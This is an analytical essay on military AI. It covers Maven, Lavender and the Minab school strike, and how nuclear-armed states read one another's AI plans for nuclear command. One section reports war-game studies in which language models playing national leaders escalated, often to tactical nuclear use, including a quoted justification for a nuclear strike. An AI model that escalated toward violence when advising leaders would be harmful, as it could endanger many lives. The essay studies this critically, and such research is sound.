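The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, is much better documented than the analyst's chatbot. Its image-recognition models pick out possible targets in drone and satellite video and mark them with yellow boxes, according to CSIS. In the same program, a user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people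 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Maven also contains language models, which let users ask questions about documents and data in ordinary English. Anthropic supplied these models, under the name Claude, until its dispute with the Pentagon. Some early coverage described the whole system as "Claude-based", but Defense One (2026) pointed out that Claude is only one part of it.

American officials have confirmed that AI played a large role in the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools were sifting vast amounts of data in seconds, as Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. CSIS says Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before.

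Maven's role in any particular strike is harder to establish, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes its exact use as unclear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This is a stronger claim than CSIS makes, because software can help strike a target that people chose years earlier.

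The Minab school seems to have been a target of that kind. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from at least 157 in Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) to 175 in Defense One. Opinio Juris noted in mid-July that the Pentagon had not issued an official statement.

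Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to newspapers. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises a New York Times account of the Pentagon's preliminary findings. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's information still showed the school as part of the base. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input.

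*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts for the strike. They said the base had probably been on a target list that the United States compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have turned up the school.

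The evidence on AI's role is mixed. Klare describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the school ended up on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. The same article quotes officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir has since changed the system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This change suggests that the old data passed through Maven, but not that Maven generated false information.

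Opinio Juris objects to asking whether an AI mistook a school for a base, because the software is part of a larger targeting operation and not a separate source of error. This is probably the best argument for giving AI some of the blame, since a military that strikes 1,000 targets in a day has less time to check each one and could not have struck so many without the software. But nobody has shown that haste caused the error in Minab. The database had been wrong for years, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the intelligence went through the optional vetting process.

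Few commentators drew conclusions about nuclear weapons from the Minab strike itself. Daniel Boguslaw's article in The New Republic connected the Iran war with the nuclear arsenal, but its argument did not rest mainly on this strike. Klare wrote for the Arms Control Association, which focuses mainly on nuclear weapons, but discussed only the risks of error and weak oversight in conventional targeting.

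### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a system called Lavender that rated the people of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it, mostly to check that the person was a man. One called this a "rubber stamp". A check of several hundred names had found that about 10% were wrong.

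The Israeli military disputed this account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, analysts received the system's output, judged whether the target qualified, and passed their decision to a more senior officer who could confirm the strike. The two accounts are compatible, since a procedure can require two human judgements and still allow too little time for them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes, and a reviewer working at that speed would be unlikely to notice many of them.

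Lavender is the clearest of the three cases of people approving what a machine gives them, but it is a poor model of a president deciding on a nuclear strike. Reviewers become careless when they have thousands of similar decisions to make, and no leader has ever had to make more than a few about nuclear use. The comparison fits the crew of a warning centre better, since they also handle a long series of routine cases. Israel has nuclear weapons, but the Lavender reporting does not cover how it would decide to use them.

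### From these cases to nuclear risk

Keating starts from the widely shared view that a human should make the final decision on nuclear use, and suggests that people imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov in that role. (Keating wrongly writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors.) Keating's main counterexample is the ship incident, in which people made every decision but still sent up planes because of a chatbot's mistake.

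Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. Keating cites Lavender and Minab as cases in which overreliance on AI may already have killed civilians, and concludes that similar errors between the United States and China could cause a world war.

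This claim is more modest than saying that machines are taking over nuclear weapons, and Keating says explicitly that the concern is people who make decisions with the help of AI. In terms of the three levels of involvement, all three cases are about AI that informs or advises people. None involves AI with launch authority or makes it more likely that any state has such a system.

The cases support the modest claim to different degrees. The ship incident supports it well, because an AI produced false information and people acted on it. Lavender shows that human approval can become a formality. Minab supports it least, because the false information was an old database entry that people had failed to correct, and an officer without AI could have relied on it too. Keating says outdated data were the likely cause but still counts the strike as a possible case of overreliance on AI.

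An error like the one about the ship could lead towards nuclear use in two ways. It could start a conventional clash between nuclear-armed states, which then escalates. The incident is direct evidence for only the first step of that path. A similar error could also affect a leader's judgement of whether a nuclear attack is coming, but the incident is only an analogy for this. The report about the ship seems to have rested on one analyst's work, whereas American nuclear warning draws on several independent sensors, and a chatbot's mistake about a cargo would not produce a matching false track on a radar.

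The analogy is more worrying, however, because a president might have much less time to check a report. Officials were able to re-examine the report on the ship, and they still caught the error only at the last moment. A president with ten minutes to decide could not have anyone check how an analyst had reached a conclusion. A second sensor also cannot check a leader's general belief, formed from earlier intelligence, that an opponent is preparing to attack.

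Nobody outside the military knows what share of AI-assisted intelligence reports is wrong, or how many of the errors go unnoticed. Human analysts also make mistakes, as they did in the *Yinhe* incident. The 2026 incident shows that an AI error can travel a long way through a military, but not that AI has made such errors more common.

### War games played by language models

Experiments in which language models play national leaders also contribute to the public picture. Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi, Anka Reuel and colleagues, including Schneider, reported the best-known early one in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, copies of a single model played eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, each country chose from 27 actions, from waiting or negotiating to a full nuclear attack, and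 a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to get into arms races, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which produced the line "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for one nuclear attack. The line became famous, but the public could not use that version, and all five models are now several generations old.

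Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents could make an action more severe than the model had chosen.

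At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully conceded, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, and Payne's percentages may not hold for them.

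Other research suggests that the choice of model also matters. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. A government that asked a language model for advice in a crisis could therefore get a more or less warlike answer depending on which model it used.

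The 95% figure comes from a game about a nuclear crisis, in which Payne's models played a role and chose from a menu with many nuclear options, and nobody would die whatever they chose. It does not measure the probability that an AI would start a nuclear war if a government put one in charge, let alone the probability that any government will. The models had also learned from a great deal of text about nuclear strategy, and from fiction in which crises rarely end quietly. No humans played the same game, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

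*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, made such a comparison between 214 national security experts and simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found considerable agreement overall, but the models' choices could be more aggressive and differed from the experts' in many individual decisions. This is better evidence of a difference between people and machines than a high rate of nuclear use in machine-only games, although the experts were not facing a real war either.

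These games differ greatly from real nuclear command systems, and no public evidence shows that any state has given a language model a role in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The games are more relevant to AI that advises the decision-maker. If an officer under pressure asked a model to draft and compare options, its tendency to escalate might affect the result. The effect of deadlines in Payne's games is a good reason to test any such tool under realistic time limits. The games have little bearing on software that recognises missile plumes or reroutes messages, because those systems do a different job and mostly use other kinds of AI.

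### Films

Most people get their idea of nuclear command from films. Hays thinks even many policymakers draw their perceptions less from technical briefings than from films such as *Dr. Strangelove*, *Fail Safe*, *WarGames*, *The Terminator* and *A House of Dynamite*.

The most famous of these films put a machine in charge of the launch. In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a device that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anyone about it. In *WarGames* (1983), the US military has given control of its missile launches to a computer that cannot tell a game from a war. The plot of *The Terminator* (1984) follows from a nuclear war started by Skynet, a defence network that turned on its makers. *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is closer to the real arrangements. It follows officials and a president responding to a single missile of unknown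 origin, and the shortage of time makes it frightening. The public is therefore most familiar with AI holding launch authority, which is the level of AI involvement with the least evidence.

Officials use these images too. On 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, was asked about reports that the US military had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran and wanted unrestricted use of American companies' models. Jiang warned that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions could bring about the dystopia of *The Terminator*, as TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) reported. Jiang did not mention nuclear weapons, but a listener who knows the film will think of them, so the comparison links conventional operations to nuclear catastrophe without an explicit argument.

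Readers abroad could find the comparison in the bilingual transcript that Tencent News published under the title *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. Xinhua, the official news agency, left it out of its English report, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), but kept the milder warning of "technological runaway".

### Whether coverage changes beliefs

There is little direct evidence that any of this changes what people believe about AI in nuclear command. The best-documented case of influence is the film *WarGames*, more than forty years ago. According to Hays, it reportedly affected President Ronald Reagan deeply, and he asked advisers pointed questions about whether outsiders could break into American nuclear systems. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose book *Dark Territory* (2016) is one of Hays's sources, traces a 1984 presidential directive on computer security to those questions.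 But Reagan was worried about hackers, and the film's other idea, that the military might let a computer control the launch, had no comparable effect on policy.

The reaction to Minab shows how quickly people can settle on AI as a cause. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* says AI is becoming the focus when things go wrong, even where there is no evidence that anyone used it. Albergotti describes an "immediate rush" to blame AI, and compares it with how a single fatal accident ended Uber's self-driving car programme. The letter may only have expressed worries the members already had, and its question was reasonable while the facts were unknown. It also concerned conventional strikes.

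A Chinese case from 2024 shows that a mistaken story about military AI can lower a company's share price. The South China Morning Post reported in January that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one made by the technology company Baidu. On the next trading day, Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong, reducing the company's value by about 36 billion Hong Kong dollars. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the newspaper had misread its source, a vague and badly written Chinese journal article that described no such link with the military. Investors clearly reacted to the report, though some may have doubted it and sold because they expected American sanctions or expected other investors to sell.

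No published study appears to have tested whether reading about Maven, Lavender or the Chinese ship makes people more likely to think that a state has put AI into its nuclear decisions. Survey experiments on automated launch measure how people respond once they are told that such a system exists. A direct test would show some people a story about conventional military AI and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups how likely they think each level of nuclear AI is. Government analysts would be more informative subjects than the general public, but their estimates are usually secret.

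## What nuclear-armed states say about one another's plans

Governments, military writers and named experts have published a good deal about AI in rival nuclear forces, but these sources differ greatly in authority. A position paper from China's foreign ministry commits the government, while an article by two researchers at a military academy does not, though it may reflect what their superiors think or what the researchers want them to think. English-speaking readers mostly rely on summaries by outsiders, who can misreport an expert's suggestion as national policy.

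In 2023, the European Leadership Network, a pan-European think tank, produced annotated bibliographies of Chinese, Russian, French and British writing on AI and nuclear decisions, with funding from the US State Department. Saltini (2023) combined them with American views in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. The Chinese volume, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), lists among China's suggestions that nuclear powers should not use AI-enabled weapons against each other's nuclear infrastructure, but the passages it quotes in support are recommendations from Chinese articles. Saltini writes that China "states" that nuclear powers should refrain from such strikes.

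Saltini found that all five states in the study fear that an adversary will bring advanced AI into its military first. Their other fears vary depending on which state is assessing which.

| Observer and observed | Main fear | Evidence cited | Role of conventional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China on the United States | A faster first strike | US military AI programmes, better sensors, Western academic work | Central |
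| United States on China | A faulty warning; for some commentators, a machine that launches | New warning sensors, signs of a launch-on-warning posture | Small |
| Russia on the United States and NATO | Attacks on its nuclear forces by AI-guided weapons, and falling behind | Western AI programmes, drones | Central |
| Western observers on Russia | A machine that launches, or early nuclear use | Perimeter, nuclear doctrine, leaders' speeches | Small |
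| Britain and France on rivals | Reckless or unethical use of AI | General claims about adversaries | Large in Britain's case |

### Chinese views of American AI

Chinese writers worry more that American AI will find China's missiles than that it will start a nuclear war. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having enough missiles left after an attack. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, many of which discuss this fear. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the risks are a major concern in Beijing.

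This argument centres on AI in conventional forces. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes an opinion article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), about swarms of drones that slip through air defences and destroy launchers, command posts and warning radars before China can retaliate. The article called the result "unilaterally assured destruction". A Chinese analyst can hold this view without believing that AI has spread from American conventional forces into American nuclear command, because the conventional forces are themselves the threat. That makes the fear easier to support than the inference that a military with AI in its targeting software also uses AI in nuclear decisions.

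In the most quoted claim in this literature, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. They were estimating what might become possible, and nothing in the public American record describes such a system.

A faster decision would also help an attacker less than the figure suggests. If a satellite spots a mobile launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, and an American missile needs 30 minutes to reach it, the launcher can move 30 to 40 kilometres when the decision takes 15 to 30 minutes. When the decision takes 90 seconds, it can still move 21 kilometres, far enough to survive a warhead aimed at its old position. The attacker would have to keep tracking the launcher and correct the missile's course in flight, or fire from much closer. China therefore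 has more to fear from AI that tracks launchers continuously than from AI that speeds up a president's decision.

Chinese experts disagree about whether such tracking will work. Some of those quoted by Su and Yuan say that AI cannot fundamentally change how well the major powers' nuclear weapons would survive an attack, and that it will mainly affect conventional war. Sceptics cited by Jamestown add that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened silos, and that submarines and mobile launchers can hide in oceans and mountains. Another expert argues that AI does not have to destroy China's deterrent, because weakening the credibility of retaliation is enough. This argument concerns how many missiles each government believes would survive, whereas the sceptics are discussing how many actually would. Both sides could therefore be right, in which case reassuring governments about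 the technology would matter more than its actual capabilities.

Some Chinese experts worry particularly about submarines. China has six Jin-class missile submarines, compared with 14 American Ohio-class ones, and an expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing considers China's inferior to those of other nuclear powers. Yet Chinese analysts also discuss using cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow waters that an opponent's submarines must pass through. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) likewise finds that China is pursuing capabilities similar to America's even though Chinese experts warn that AI could weaken deterrence.

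Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argue that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse a nuclear system so fast that its owner could not tell who was responsible, which would add to the pressure to use the weapons while they still worked. Jiang (2026) reports a similar concern about cyberattacks in the wider Chinese strategic community, and writes that satellite internet services such as Starlink have blurred the line between space security and cybersecurity. This is another example of entanglement, in this case with a private company's network.

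Much of the evidence in this literature is American. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022 and found that the writers treat the United States as a competitor, a model to copy and a source of anxiety. Interest rose sharply, especially after the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy of 2014, which Chinese strategists read as a plan to widen America's lead through AI, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a leading player of the board game Go in 2016. Some of the writers describe China's military AI as "relatively lagging behind", at a time when American news outlets were running headlines that China had won the race.

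The sample is biased because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Two of the few dissenters, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that reforms built on a vague idea of what AI can do would harm the PLA.

Chinese authors also borrow from Western scholars. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose list of nuclear uses for AI follows a 2019 article by the British-based academic James Johnson. An American analyst who read that list in a Chinese journal might take it as independent evidence of Chinese thinking, or even plans, although it partly restates a Western argument.

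### AI in China's own nuclear command

The Chinese government says much less about its own plans. Its 2021 position paper on military AI requires that people control weapon systems and can suspend them at any time, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and Yuan note that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command focuses on China's competitors, but they find a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should stay in a supporting role and that people should make the final decision. This expert view predates the formal understanding with Washington in November 2024.

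Chinese experts see benefits mostly in early warning. Data could overwhelm commanders during an attack, and software could screen it and separate false alarms from real ones, giving leaders more time. Some scholars go further and imagine AI that offers commanders a set of possible responses, which would move its role from processing warning data to advising the decision-maker.

American readers would recognize the dangers they list. They warn that little real training data exists, that an enemy could poison it, and that people will not trust a system that cannot explain its conclusions. One author quoted by Su and Yuan argues that automated warning makes a false alarm harder to stop. Another proposes that the nuclear powers ban AI from nuclear command and control altogether. Jamestown's experts also warn of deepfakes, such as a fabricated video of a foreign leader that reaches an intelligence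 agency during a crisis.

One passage could alarm a foreign reader who saw it out of context. Its author writes that launchers able to strike more autonomously are technically achievable, and that the obstacles are reliability, law, public opinion and the military's own trust. The author is discussing how AI and nuclear weapons might combine in general, and does not describe a Chinese project. Su and Yuan also point to a political obstacle, the Communist Party's insistence on complete control over the army. The Party does not want its generals acting alone, so it has little reason to let software do so.

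### American views of China

American assessments focus on China's nuclear posture. According to Jamestown, the Pentagon judged in December 2024 that China was building space and ground sensors that would let it launch on warning. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, says China is probably adopting what it calls "early warning counterstrike". The paper is less certain about how China will organise this, including how much authority leaders will delegate and how much verification they will demand before firing.

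Neither judgement is about AI. Outside analysts connect them to AI by reasoning that a country with many new sensors and a few minutes to interpret their data will want software to help. This argument is better than one based on Chinese drones because it starts from a need within the nuclear forces. It supports a conclusion about software in early warning, but not about launch authority.

Fusing sensor data raises the fear of a faulty warning. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts indicate evolving safeguards for early warning counterstrike posture* argues that the PLA's wish to react faster, and its attempts to fuse data from many sensors, weaken the rule that two different kinds of sensor should confirm an attack. If software merges satellite and radar data before anyone has looked at them separately, an error in one can distort how the other is read, and an officer may see a confident alert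 based on a single doubtful signal. American systems that fuse data could have the same weakness.

Some American commentators fear that a machine could launch nuclear weapons. Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* raises the possibility that killing China's leaders would set off an automatic nuclear strike. It also says that China routinely threatens to use nuclear weapons first, although China's declared policy is not to do so. The article is good evidence that this fear exists in American debate, but it gives no evidence that China has such a system.

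China's conventional programmes play a smaller part in these assessments. The PLA openly aims to fight "intelligentised" wars, in which AI is used at every level, and Stanciuc reports that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences. If those missiles carry nuclear warheads, AI would be part of a nuclear weapon but not part of the decision to use it. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the American and Chinese AI action plans published in 2025 both leave out nuclear command. Analysts in either country can interpret the other's omission as indifference or concealment.

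China therefore fears that an American attack could disarm it, while the United States fears that a Chinese system will mistakenly detect an attack. These fears reinforce each other, because the obvious way to avoid being disarmed is to launch sooner, which raises the risk of launching on a false alarm.

### Russia and the shadow of Perimeter

Russian leaders describe AI as essential for their country. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and in 2021 he called for AI in decision-support systems for commanders at all levels, especially the tactical level. Zatsepina cites research showing that Russian leaders present Western military AI as a direct threat and fear falling behind both the United States and China. These are official views, but they concern AI and military power in general.

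The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) describes two groups of Russian authors whose work only occasionally overlaps. One group writes in military journals about how to use AI for maintenance, warning and command. The other writes in international relations journals about whether AI will upset the nuclear balance. Foreigners who read only one group will therefore see Russia as either keen to automate or worried about automation, depending on which group they read.

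Some Russian writers fear that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts. Like Chinese writers, they see conventional military AI as a danger in itself. Russia has since suffered a similar attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by lorry and used them to destroy or damage long-range bombers at several airfields, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukrainian officials said that some of the drones could use AI to complete their flight if they lost contact with their pilots. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and aimed to stop the bombers from firing conventional missiles at its cities, but Russian planners could reasonably ask what a larger power might do with the same method.

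The clearest Russian statement about AI in nuclear decisions comes from experts at a Defence Ministry research centre. They wrote in 2021 that decisions on using strategic nuclear forces needed support, "definitely using AI" to analyse a changing political and military situation, and that officials should keep the final say. Their statement is closer to an official position than an academic's article would be, but it is a recommendation and does not show that Russia has built such a tool. Shakirov, who compiled the Russian bibliography, also quotes a passage about a missile launch that Russian radars detected. The equipment established that something had taken off, but the crew studied the missile's path before deciding whether the warning was valid.

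Outside views of Russia usually start from Perimeter, the Soviet-era system for retaliating after the leadership is dead. In an article from 2018 or later for the Russian International Affairs Council, the Russian researcher Dmitry Stefanovich says that Perimeter could in theory launch missiles automatically, but that a human always remains in the chain. Popular accounts often leave out the human. The 311 Institute, a technology blog, quotes the commentator Khrolenko as saying that Perimeter's control system is based on AI software and will itself decide to retaliate. That contradicts both Stefanovich and David Hoffman's history, in which a crew in a bunker takes the final step.

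For a foreign analyst, Perimeter is much better evidence about Russia than a combat drone is, because it shows that Moscow greatly feared a strike on its leadership but still did not adopt full automation. That fear has lasted. Saltini notes that current Russian doctrine treats an attack on nuclear command as possible grounds for nuclear use. Stefanovich thinks that handing authority to machines "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates quickly. Quoting this forecast without its condition makes it sound like a plan.

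Stefanovich is more worried that officers might come to form their picture of a crisis entirely from a machine's conclusions. He writes that elements of AI already support management decisions about Russia's strategic nuclear forces. This may include quite old software, since the official encyclopaedia of Russia's missile forces counts expert systems as AI, and these programs can apply rules written by people without learning from data.

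### Britain and France

Britain and France appear in this literature more as states worried about others than as sources of worry. French public sources contain little about AI in nuclear forces. Saltini attributes this to French experts' view that the technology was too immature to discuss seriously and to the country's tradition of conservative debate about deterrence. The French concern is that other nuclear powers might rely on AI too heavily or use it unethically. This is an outsider's reading of limited evidence. The European Leadership Network's *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* draws on official strategies and speeches, but also on scholars' studies and on articles that officers wrote during their higher military education, which are weak evidence of the president's views.

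Britain's defence AI strategy says that adversaries will use AI in ways Britain would consider "unethical and unsafe", and mentions claims that current conflicts have served as test beds for autonomous systems. The threats it lists are cyber and information warfare, surveillance, faster military operations and autonomous weapons. The passage is mostly about non-nuclear uses of AI and does not accuse anyone of automating a nuclear launch.

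French nuclear policy has changed since Saltini's 2023 account. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that in March 2026 President Macron announced a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" to protect other European states. Russian analysts therefore have more reason to study French nuclear command than when the ELN bibliographies came out.

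### India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

The ELN project covered only the five nuclear powers that are permanent members of the UN Security Council. SIPRI published a volume of South Asian perspectives in 2020, before the current generation of AI. The other four nuclear-armed states are therefore harder to compare with these five, but this gap in the research is not evidence of how much they use AI or fear it.

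India and Pakistan are the nuclear-armed states that fought each other most recently. Perry World House describes a conflict of several days in May 2025 in which India struck deep inside Pakistan. That September, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that, for the first time, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast missiles able to carry nuclear warheads against another. His accusation combines a fear of AI in conventional weapons with a fear of missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, which give the defender minutes to guess which kind is coming. The accusation could be true even if India had not put AI into its nuclear command.

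American commentary on the region is more speculative. The Pacific Research Institute article quotes a commentator who imagines India and Pakistan with an AI threat-detection system such as Palantir's Gotham, a commercial data-analysis product. The scenario goes straight from this product to nuclear war, without evidence that either country uses it for nuclear warning.

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces is unusually explicit. It says that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". The law does not mention AI. "Automatically" could mean by computer, as readers familiar with Perimeter may assume, but it fits equally well with orders that Kim Jong Un has given his officers in advance. Kim has also attended tests of attack drones that state media described as using AI, but those tests don't indicate which reading is correct.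 The law is much stronger evidence about North Korea's nuclear command, because it shows the same fear of losing the leadership that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it has no declared policy on using AI to help command them. Reports about Lavender, the obvious source for guesses about Israel's approach, concern a conventional campaign against an opponent with no nuclear weapons.

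### Force size and deterrence traditions

The same software looks more threatening to a country with a smaller arsenal. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a surprise attack would destroy 90% of a country's warheads today and 99% with better tracking. Russia has about 1,800 deployed warheads, so the number surviving would fall from 180 to 18. China has about 620 warheads in all, so its number would fall from 62 to 6. Eighteen warheads could still destroy many cities, whereas an attacker might hope to stop six with missile defences. An American official's assurance that AI will not make a disarming strike on Russia possible, even if true, would therefore not reassure China.

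The kinds of AI a state has reason to worry about also depend on the makeup of its nuclear forces. Britain has no land-based missiles and keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. Software that finds lorries in satellite images does not threaten its deterrent, but software that reliably found the submarine on patrol could immediately remove most of that deterrent. China has reason to watch several kinds of AI because it has built about 320 silos, which are easy to find but hard to destroy, and also has mobile launchers, which are hard to find but easy to destroy.

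Doctrine also shapes the uses of AI that each state expects. Saltini reasons that a country that has promised not to use nuclear weapons first will want AI mainly for detecting an attack, protecting its forces and retaliating, while countries that allow for first use may also value quick advice about limited strikes. An outsider cannot tell these purposes apart by looking at the software, because a program that shortens the time from warning to order would help both a country that wants to retaliate before its missiles are hit and one that plans to strike first. American planners who doubt China's no-first-use pledge may therefore see preparation for an attack in a program that Chinese planners see as insurance.

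Zatsepina finds a deeper difference in what Russians and Westerners mean by deterrence. In the Western idea, a state threatens to respond and hopes never to have to. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "holding back" or "restraining", and includes active steps to stop an opponent before it acts. It covers conventional weapons, diplomacy and information as well as nuclear forces. In Russian doctrine, it is an advantage to keep the opponent unsure about when and how Russia would retaliate.

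In a crisis, Russia might move missile launchers and jam communications to persuade NATO to back down. If NATO's software had learned that such moves usually come before an attack, it could report that one was imminent, even while working as designed. A human in the loop would see a plausible assessment that agreed with what most Western officers already believed. Russian software built on Russian assumptions could misread a Western signal in the same way. No case of software making this mistake is known, but people have made this kind of mistake without AI. Zatsepina cites Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who say that Western analysts wrongly credited Russia with a strategy of exploiting America's lack of small nuclear weapons, an idea absent from Russian military doctrine.

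Political relations may influence how states view one another's military AI. One Chinese author quoted by Su and Yuan writes that Russia already uses AI at long-range radar stations to pick out military targets among hundreds of aircraft tracks. Another says Russia is well ahead of every country except the United States in military AI. Neither passage describes Russia's military AI as a danger to China, although Russia has about three times as many deployed warheads as China has in total.

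## How track two dialogues carry these perceptions

Many of the experts whose articles foreign analysts study also meet those analysts in person. At a track two dialogue, an American can ask a Chinese scholar whether a worrying passage in a military journal describes a real project or only a possibility. Officials of nuclear-armed states rarely discuss nuclear command with one another, so these meetings are among the few places where experts can challenge the other side's mistaken beliefs about their own country's AI. The meetings can also make a mistaken belief seem better founded, because a claim heard from a Chinese expert sounds more convincing than one read in translation.

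### From the meeting room to the official's desk

A think tank or university in each country usually convenes the talks, and a government agency or a foundation pays for them. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to reduce the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, funded the main US-China nuclear dialogues from 2004 to 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, have paid for the Brookings Institution's talks on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The conveners choose the guests and the agenda, so they largely decide whose perceptions the participants hear.

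Most participants are academics, think-tank researchers, and retired officials and officers. The DTRA-funded talks were track 1.5 because serving officials also attended, in a private capacity. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, describe the rules from experience as participants. The organisers opened each round by reminding everyone that they spoke only for themselves and that nobody should quote them by name. This lets a colonel say things that the defence ministry has not approved. But the other side has to guess whether the remark was a personal opinion or a hint from the colonel's superiors, and someone who reads only the summary may not know that a colonel made it.

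Serving officials who attend track two dialogues hear the views directly, while others rely on participants to report back. After a track two meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the American delegation met staff at the US embassy in Beijing and later briefed the State Department offices for strategic stability and for China (Peach 2026, *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*). People also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Colin Kahl, for example, ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden before he became head of the American side of the Brookings talks.

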